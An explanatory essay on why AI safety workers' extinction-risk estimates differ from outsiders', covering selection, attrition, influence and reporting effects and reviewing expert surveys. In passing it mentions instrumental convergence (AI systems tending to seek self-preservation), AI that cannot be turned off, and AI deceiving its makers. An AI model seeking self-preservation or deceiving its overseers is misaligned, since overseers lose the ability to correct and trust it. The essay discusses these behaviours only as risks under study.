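# How selection and affiliation shape the risk estimates of people who work on AI safety

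## Why might people inside an organisation hold different beliefs from people outside it?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people in the field give a risk estimate, informally called a "p(doom)", which is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Prominent figures have given estimates from well under 1 per cent to above 95 per cent, and people who work on AI safety tend to give higher estimates than people who do not.

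Most people who work on AI safety are employed by one of four kinds of organisation. Safety nonprofits exist mainly to study or reduce AI risk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California is one of the oldest. AI companies such as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build the most capable models and employ their own safety staff. Funders such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) pay for much of the nonprofits' work. Governments also run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models. Anyone who works for one of these organisations counts as an insider, but insiders at MIRI and Anthropic have different colleagues, sources of funding and reasons to be careful about what they say.

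Two people can give different risk estimates without disagreeing, because they may be answering different questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found that the phrase "existential catastrophe" was ambiguous. Most used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction. Some talked about a takeover by AI, others about permanent damage to society. Estimates also depend on whether they cover the next decade or the century, and on whether they assume that somebody builds superintelligence. McLean asked respondents to answer from their own model of the world, and deferring to others instead can change the answer a great deal. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave more than 50 per cent as his independent impression and 10 to 20 per cent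 after taking other people's views into account.

### Five routes to a different answer

When people inside and outside an organisation answer the same question differently, some of the difference may predate the job. People who already think the risk is high have more reason to take work reducing it, and employers like applicants who share the mission. This is selection in, which McLean warned of in the interview study because everyone approached was already at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

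Attrition also shifts an organisation's average view, because members whose views no longer fit leave, even though no individual's view has changed. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, summarises the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider's 1987 theory that organisations attract and choose people who suit them, and that those who don't fit leave.

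Influence occurs when belonging to the group changes a person's beliefs, through the group's arguments, norms, rewards and friendships. It includes the effect of hearing arguments that people pass on mainly because they support one conclusion (one-sided evidence). It also includes motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they have reason to want, usually without noticing.

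An information advantage also changes people's beliefs after they join, because they learn things that outsiders don't know. Staff at an AI company, for example, can watch how a model behaves months before its release. The last route is reporting, where a contract, loyalty, caution or the audience changes what people say but not what they believe.

All five can push an estimate up or down. Worried people may seek jobs at a safety nonprofit and refuse to work for a company that builds the technology. A company's employees may play down a danger to protect its sales. A research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders because its funding depends on them, as Goldman (2001) suggests of research fields in general in *Experts*.

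A single event can fit several routes. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years at that company and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage in building a model. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. If that is right, a reporting effect makes the companies' public estimates too low. The resignation was also a case of attrition, since a worried person left the staff. Coxon may have seen something outsiders have not, absorbed the worry from colleagues, or arrived with it. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) contrasted the episode with the opinion of security experts, who thought that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.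 Their view is just as hard to interpret, since they may lack the insiders' knowledge or be free of the insiders' influence.

### What each route predicts

All five routes produce a gap between insiders' and outsiders' beliefs, so comparing the two groups at a single point in time cannot distinguish between the routes. They lead to different results when people change jobs, answer anonymously or have their forecasts scored.

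| Route | Same person, before and after a job change | Anonymous answers | Forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection in | Differs from outsiders before joining; no shift afterwards | Gap remains | Joining brings no improvement |
| Attrition | Leavers differ from stayers before they go; no shift afterwards | Gap remains among current staff; adding former staff changes it | Leaving brings no change; agreement among stayers is weaker evidence |
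| Influence | Moves towards the group's view after joining, probably more with time | Gap remains | Members tend to be wrong together when the group is wrong |
| Information advantage | Moves after joining, in whichever direction the facts point | Gap remains until the facts come out | Insiders do better on questions the facts bear on |
| Reporting | Stated figure changes on joining or leaving; belief does not | Answers differ from the same people's public statements | Public forecasts do worse than private ones |

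Comparing people before and after they join is the most useful way to separate selection from influence, and psychologists have done this in other occupations. Bardi and colleagues measured the values of new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain, first shortly after they started and again later. In all three groups, values already fitted the new setting at the first measurement, which suggests selection. The clearest later shift towards the new setting was among the migrants, whose work, home, friends and language had all changed at once. Because the first measurement came after the start, very quick influence could be mistaken for selection.

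Values are also harder to change than opinions. The same paper describes a 1999 study by Guimond in which engineering students started with similar views on punishing criminals to social science and art students, but became more punitive during their studies. A risk estimate is closer to an opinion than to a value, so influence may matter more in AI safety than it did among the police recruits.

A larger German study, *Longitudinal transactions between personality and occupational roles*, followed 640 people starting work, 2,854 changing jobs and 4,137 staying in the same job over five years. It found substantial selection among people starting work or changing jobs, while the clearest signs that a job shapes personality appeared among those who stayed. Beliefs about risk may not behave like personality, but if they do, selection should be easiest to see among new recruits and the job's influence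 among long-serving staff.

An anonymous survey can reveal whether people misreport their beliefs, provided they trust the promise of anonymity, but it can't reveal where sincere beliefs came from. If it still finds a large gap between insiders and outsiders, that result doesn't show whether the insiders already held their beliefs when they joined the organisation or formed them while working there.

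Influence and information are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because a new employee's estimate changes in both cases and the employee will probably describe both as learning. Publishing the information would help, because if outsiders who see the same facts change their estimates as much as the insiders did, the facts explain the change.

People would most like to judge risk estimates by their accuracy. Goldman thinks that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert, and explains how someone without expertise can check one. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether a prediction was right. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened, and a safe century would not show that an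 estimate of 20 per cent was mistaken. Forecasters have to be scored on nearer questions instead, such as what a model will be able to do by next summer, and skill at those may carry over only partly to estimating extinction risk.

### A gap without a change of mind

People can easily underestimate how large a gap selection can create between the beliefs of insiders and outsiders. Suppose ten people see the same evidence and put the risk at 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent, for a mean of 12.6. The four with estimates of 10 per cent or more then join a safety organisation, and the other six don't. The joiners' mean estimate is 27.5 per cent, about ten times the others' mean of 2.7, even though nobody has learned anything new, come under pressure or changed their mind.

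Attrition can add to this. Suppose the person at 10 per cent, now the least worried member, tires of gloomier colleagues and quits. The mean inside rises to 33.3 per cent, and the mean outside rises to 3.7 per cent because the leaver is more worried than anyone already there. Both groups now look more alarmed, although none of the ten people has changed their estimate.

The same sorting can produce low averages. If all ten had the chance to work for an AI company, and only the two with estimates of 30 and 50 refused on principle, the eight who accepted would have a mean estimate of 5.75.

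We can't tell from the ten estimates alone which group is right, because that depends on why the estimates differed in the first place. If all ten people are equally good judges and their errors are random, the best guess is somewhere in the middle of the whole set (the mean is 12.6, the median 5), so the joiners' estimates are too high and the others' too low. Selection also affects the outsiders' figure of 2.7, because it removed the joiners from that group, so it would be a mistake to correct only the insiders' figure and treat the outsiders' as neutral.

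Selection changes the average estimate among outsiders more when a larger share of the pool joins. Suppose 1,000 people have the same spread of views and only four join, with estimates of 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The joiners' mean is still 27.5 per cent, but the mean of the remaining 996 is about 12.5 per cent, almost the same as before the four left. Since few people work on AI safety, selection into the field should hardly change the general public's average. It could matter more in a small pool, such as professional forecasters who have studied AI closely, if many of the worried ones have already moved into AI safety.

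Alternatively, the ten may not be equally good judges of risk. Those who joined may notice warning signs earlier, which would make their figure of 27.5 more accurate, or they may be more easily frightened by vivid threats, which would make the estimate of the six who stayed out more accurate. The gap alone can't show which explanation is right, because it would be the same in every case.

### Discounting a speaker and rejecting an argument

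Pointing to someone's employer does not refute their risk estimate. Logic textbooks call this kind of argument a circumstantial *ad hominem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists' studies which find that pollution from their factories is within the law. The studies are self-serving, but they may still be sound. Anyone can make the same kind of argument in debates about AI, by saying that safety researchers need the danger to be large to keep their grants, or that company staff need it to be small to protect the value of their shares. Such claims may be true of someone's motives, but they contain no information about AI.

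In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock agrees with the textbooks that it would be an error to offer someone's affiliation as proof that their position is wrong, but unlike them he doubts that people really do this. One of his cases is a 2005 talk on climate change, in which a slide stated that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to the speaker that such a remark is a warning to examine the critics' arguments with care, and the speaker agreed that this was the point. Hitchcock concludes that mentioning an affiliation can properly put listeners on their guard.

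It makes sense to be wary when a speaker asks to be taken at their word. Goldman argues that a layperson who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in a rival and nothing else to go on can reasonably trust the rival more. He cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures show that readers should have expected a company-sponsored study to be favourable, though they don't show which studies were wrong, and companies may have paid for trials of more promising drugs.

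An example with invented numbers shows how much a listener should discount a statement because of the speaker's affiliation. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain safety test misses dangerous behaviour, and then a researcher with no known stake says that it does. Researchers of this kind would say so 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The statement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so the listener should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent. If the speaker instead comes from a campaign group whose members would say so 95 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 90 per cent if it were false, the listener should raise the estimate only from 20 to about 21 per cent. The listener has no reason to go below 20 per cent, because predictable testimony is still weak evidence for the claim.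 If a member of the same group said that the test worked, that would be stronger evidence, and the listener should lower the estimate to about 11 per cent.

An argument needs less trust, because the listener can check it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the point in terms of probability:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once someone knows the whole argument and can follow it, learning who believes it gives them no further evidence about its conclusion. Yudkowsky compares this to judging whether a pavement is slippery. In his example, night-time makes a slippery pavement more likely only because the sprinkler runs at night, so someone who already knows the sprinkler is on can ignore the time of day.

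The equation describes an ideal, and Yudkowsky grants that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. An early commenter on the essay added that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. The same applies to risk estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent can usually defend the claim that AI systems might deceive their makers, and a reader can examine that defence regardless of who wrote it. But the choice of 30 per cent rather than 10 or 60 rests largely on judgement, so for that part the reader has to weigh the person's testimony.

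Agreement among many people is weaker evidence than it seems when they got their views from the same source. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if, given what the first expert believes, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who would have repeated the first expert's view either way adds no evidence. If forty colleagues reached a risk estimate of 30 per cent by separate reasoning, their agreement is strong evidence, but if they all took the figure from the same senior researcher, it is worth about as much as that researcher's estimate alone. The same applies to forty sceptics who took their estimate from one well-known critic.

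## How far do risk estimates differ by affiliation?

In surveys, people who work on AI safety typically put the risk between 10 and 30 per cent, while the typical AI researcher puts it at about 5 per cent. Few of these surveys recorded where each person worked, and those that did reached only a handful of safety researchers. The questions also covered different disasters over different periods, which explains part of the gap.

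### The newest surveys

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people said 70 or more.

The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could end or permanently disempower humanity. Respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence.

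The organisers invited people who lead work on existential risk, so the estimates were bound to be high, but the highest was still 19 times the lowest. One critic guessed that the circle the organisers drew on accounts for about 30 per cent of thinking in the field. The critic also objected that the organisers had recommended memos by some of that circle's best-known members, which could have swayed answers about which risks to prioritise. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

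*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers directly with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 answers, a response rate of about 10 per cent. Academics made up 66 per cent of respondents, people in industry 16 per cent and safety researchers 9 per cent. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), rather than estimating a probability. Some statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for five of the nine statements.

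| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

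Academics and people in industry gave similar answers to most of the statements, while safety researchers' answers differed from both groups'. If a commercial stake were the main influence on people in industry, their answers would probably differ more from those of academics. But Field's industry group includes any engineer or researcher in the area, and many may have no stake in a company that builds frontier models.

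Some of the disagreement is about what the technology can do. Safety researchers were much more willing to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, and people who believe this have more reason to worry than people who expect the methods to stall.

The safety researchers' averages come from very few people. The group made up nine per cent of the 111 respondents, or ten people, and all nine of its averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey, so they may have learned the subject from the same people.

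Larger panels in 2026 have added little evidence on how risk estimates differ by affiliation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated employees of AI companies from academic economists and policy researchers, but asked them about the US economy, not about catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did ask about catastrophe, but reported the anonymous answers of its 272 experts only for the group as a whole.

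The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which covers the panel's first three months, reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is consistent with Field's result for academics and industry. The LEAP comparison doesn't show whether staff at frontier AI companies answer like everyone else in industry, and safety organisations were not one of its categories.

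### Differences among safety researchers

An older survey found a much larger gap inside the field than any of these. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four (38 per cent) answered. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was about 40 per cent and the median 30.

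Twenty-seven people named their employer. The mean risk estimate was 80 per cent among those who named MIRI, about 21 per cent among those who named OpenAI, and 28 per cent among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. MIRI and OpenAI staff would both ordinarily count as insiders, but their means differed by almost 60 percentage points.

But only five people named MIRI as their employer. If one of them had answered 50 points lower, MIRI's mean would have been 10 points lower. Bensinger had asked 17 people there, and the other 12 either didn't answer or didn't name their employer. Those 12 may have been more or less alarmed than the five. The people who left the employer question blank must have had a higher mean than those who named an employer other than MIRI, because otherwise the overall mean could not have reached 40 per cent. Some of them may have worked at MIRI.

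Bensinger's other question asked about the same loss of value as a result of too little technical safety research. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the probability of a similar outcome above 10 per cent. Among the 19 researchers who declared one of those organisations, 11 (58 per cent) gave an answer above 10 per cent. Bensinger suggested that opinion may have shifted in the four years between, but he also thought the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

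At about the same time, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 (56 per cent) responded. Their mean risk estimate was 23 per cent and their median was 10 per cent, a third of the median in Bensinger's survey.

The two surveys reached different people. Bensinger wrote mainly to a few organisations. His question also counted futures that were good but fell far short of what was possible, which some respondents said had raised their figures. Bensinger worked at MIRI, and many respondents knew he thought the risk was high. He warned that some might have leaned towards the answer they thought he wanted. He also checked whether MIRI staff were more likely to answer and found little sign of it. They made up about 15 per cent of the people he asked and 19 per cent of the respondents who declared an employer.

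The surveys also differed in how people answered. Bensinger's respondents could write any number, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of options, fourteen of them below 10 per cent. People often take the spread of options as a hint about what a normal answer is, so a list with so many small numbers may have lowered the estimates. Or it may have made them more accurate, because someone who believes the risk is 2 per cent can easily round up to 5 or 10 when asked to write a number. The surveys differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

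### AI researchers in general

Surveys of AI researchers, most of whom don't work on safety, provide the usual figure for comparison with the estimates of people who do. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes one of the earliest, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey recorded respondents' academic disciplines (107 of 170 were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers) and their self-rated expertise.

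AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent when the question set no time limit, 5 per cent when it covered only the next 100 years, and 10 per cent when it specified that the cause was humans' inability to control AI.

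The 10 per cent figure is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the wording. Naming a cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by Katja Grace, who led the survey, reports that researchers in industry and in academia both gave median risk estimates of at least 5 per cent. In a 2019 survey by a different team, 524 of 2,652 machine learning researchers answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that does every task better than humans. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a similar question in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

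For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77 per cent of them from universities and research organisations. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent.

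These results and those of AI Impacts can both be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. In AI Impacts' survey, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. The 3 per cent figure measures how many researchers rank extinction first, so it can't be read as a risk estimate.

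O'Donovan and colleagues also found that respondents who worked in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They named hype as their main worry more often (7 per cent against 4) and jobs slightly more often (9 against 7). Almost none named the environment, compared with 2 per cent in universities. People in firms may be playing down the dangers, or they may understand the products better. These differences are much smaller than the gap between safety researchers and everyone else.

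### Prior thought and higher estimates

In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave about the same odds of very bad outcomes as those who had thought about it less, or somewhat higher odds. Field found that people who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

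Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, since people can hardly be convinced by an argument they have never heard. But people's existing views could explain the pattern just as easily, because someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about the risks, and someone who finds the fear silly will probably not learn the vocabulary.

Expecting AGI could also make researchers both think more about its consequences and fear them more, without the thinking having caused the fear. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5 per cent of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't.

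Field tried to test the effect of arguments by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, and many respondents may have already known the arguments. As with job changes, a better test would follow the same people, starting before they became interested in the subject.

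### The people who don't answer

A large share of the people invited to each survey in this section did not respond, and in most of the surveys the great majority did not. If the people who respond differ from those who do not, the results are wrong even when everyone answers sincerely. This error is called non-response bias.

In 2023, AI Impacts invited 20,000 researchers to take its survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways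 of thinking about risk. If many sceptics declined for such reasons, the survey overstates how worried AI researchers are.

In reply, Grace argues that most people who declined the survey couldn't have known it would ask about risk. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part, whatever their views. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, since they were unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

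In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent. Suppose that the true share among everyone invited was only 10 per cent. With an overall response rate of 15 per cent, the bias would have to be so strong that 87 per cent of the worried researchers answered and only 7 per cent of the rest did. That is very hard to believe, given the vague invitation.

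A smaller error would need a smaller difference in response rates. If the true share was 40 per cent, the worried would have had to answer about twice as often as the others (roughly 22 per cent against 10), and the median for all researchers would be below 5 per cent. Nobody has measured how far response rates differ by opinion, but AI Impacts found that women answered at 66 per cent of the average rate and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84 per cent. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, while those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so these two biases work in opposite directions.

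The number of people who refuse on principle seems to be small. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research. Grace thinks that even 10 per cent of non-respondents would be a high guess. If that many stayed away on principle and all of them would have answered below 5 per cent, while the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the share answering 5 per cent or more would fall from 58 per cent to about 53. So it is reasonable to conclude that a large minority of AI researchers, and perhaps a majority, take the possibility seriously, but the exact median is less reliable.

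Self-selection can be far stronger when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, they answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers, and their median was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

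O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is also open to selection bias. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the people invited. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Both teams got results that suit their outlook. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community and found that researchers take extinction seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues, who want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public, found that few researchers put extinction first. This can happen without cheating, because the choice of question strongly influences the result.

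The name on an invitation might also affect who answers. AI Impacts varied the names and logos on its 2022 invitations, using combinations of Oxford, MIRI and others, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. Grace calls this an informal test, since other parts of the invitation changed too. The test also measured only whether people replied, not whether a MIRI logo changed their estimates.

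Risk estimates can differ more between question wordings than between any two employers. The next table compares questions about serious harm from AI. Two of its rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports forecasts that the institute's panel made in May and June 2026.

| Event | Deadline | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | 2030 | Saeri and colleagues' experts | 21.5% (mean) |
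| AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 62% (median) |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Grace and colleagues' AI authors | 5% (median) |

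Two expert panels estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2030, and one estimate was more than twenty times the other. Most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions of catastrophe, since a $100 billion loss is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Means also tend to be higher than medians when a few people give very large numbers. Selection may also have contributed, since Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge only the risks they knew best, and people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously.

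Estimates of the same risk can also vary greatly with how the question is asked. In an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Some people who write 5 per cent may therefore mean only that the risk is small. Grace doubts that this explains AI Impacts' results, partly because someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5, and because many respondents gave 10 per cent or more.

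Which group looks more worried can depend on the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 70 per cent for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62 per cent and the general public 35. But in a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38.

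## Who joins, who stays away and who leaves?

Safety researchers may have put the risk higher than other AI experts did before they took the job. In Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, psychologists' standard account of this kind of sorting, organisations attract and choose people who suit them and lose those who don't, so their staff grow more alike over time. Schneider wrote that "the people make the place", meaning that a firm is cautious mainly because it employs cautious people.

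### How well the model holds up

In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. The managers' personalities differed between organisations and between industries by more than chance would produce.

That is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* that organisations can differ on average while the people within each one still vary. A comparison at a single date also can't show staff becoming more alike. Their study took measurements at several points in time and found that employers' choices contributed most to similarity within organisations, while applicants' choices contributed most to differences between them.

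Other evidence is weaker. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need tested. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, add that personality and values also vary with occupation, so researchers can mistake the effect of a profession for the effect of personality. If an AI safety nonprofit is staffed by philosophers and programmers, some of their shared outlook may come from those professions.

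Political opinions resemble risk estimates more closely than personality does, and the best evidence on them comes from *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024). Chinoy and Koenen matched online CVs to voter records for 34.5 million Americans, then studied about 1.1 million who had changed jobs once. Suppose two people make the same move between employers, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, and the researchers check both people's party registration in 2016. The later mover hasn't met the new colleagues yet, so any match with the colleagues' politics must come from selection. If the earlier mover matches them more closely, the difference comes from influence.

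Chinoy and Koenen found that selection explained about 80 per cent of the match between workers' politics and those of their workplaces, and influence about 20 per cent. Moving from a workplace with no Republicans to one with only Republicans made people without a party 5 percentage points more likely to register as Republican, but had essentially no effect on people who already belonged to a party. They also cite studies of doctors and investment professionals in which people whose politics clashed with their workplace were more likely to leave.

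Influence could matter more, relative to selection, in AI safety than in party politics. American adults have usually heard of both parties before they start a job, whereas many recruits to AI safety first hear its main arguments through the field itself. People also rarely change their party registration, but they can revise a risk estimate in an afternoon.

### Routes into the field

Many people come to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the resulting group as an "epistemic community", one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus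 group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very advanced AI), follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company.

Ahmed and colleagues describe recruitment and research as reinforcing each other. The community that offers a student friends and a career also produces the research the student uses to judge the danger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their study to describe close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, with some risk that everyone comes to think alike. The study describes how the community works but does not measure how far anyone's risk estimate moved.

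*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports results from a 2023 survey. The funder asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named the career adviser 80,000 Hours, 12 per cent named effective altruism conferences and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's own team funded.

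The funder ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and it chose people who had entered the field or looked promising. The sample leaves out students who went to the same reading groups and found the arguments unconvincing. The figures therefore show how people in the field got there, but not what share of newcomers the arguments persuade.

The careers described in the essay show both selection and influence. One researcher decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, before he knew that anyone worked on making it safe. Another had always thought superintelligence would be frightening but expected it long after his death. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there and became more convinced as language models improved. A third left a workshop persuaded that AI safety was "a big deal". An employer who questioned these people on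 their first day would have found them all already worried and attributed this to selection, although contact with the field had persuaded at least one of them before the job began.

Several mild filters in a row can sort people strongly. Suppose 1,600 students hear a talk on AI risk, and a fifth of them, 320, already find the danger serious. At each of three later steps (joining a reading group, applying for a fellowship, taking a job), half of the worried students and a quarter of the others continue. Forty worried students and 20 unworried ones reach the end, so the worried share has risen from a fifth to two-thirds without anyone changing their mind.

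Hiring for commitment to reducing AI risk also affects who joins, because it tends to exclude able applicants who think the risk is small. Small nonprofits have good reason to look for commitment, since they often can't match AI companies' pay and need people who will stay. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a discussion of recruitment, one contributor noted that organisations could be selective enough to take the top 1 per cent of talented applicants, and wanted the field to grow while "preserving the culture and values".

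Established academics are among the people who stay away. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. A professor who doubts the premise has little reason to join, so people in the field never hear the objections that the professor would have raised in everyday conversation.

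### Founders and the unilateralist's curse

Founders select themselves. Suppose several people could each build a risky technology. They all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether building it would do more good than harm. The person who rates the danger lowest is the most likely to go ahead, and one person is enough for the technology to be built. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

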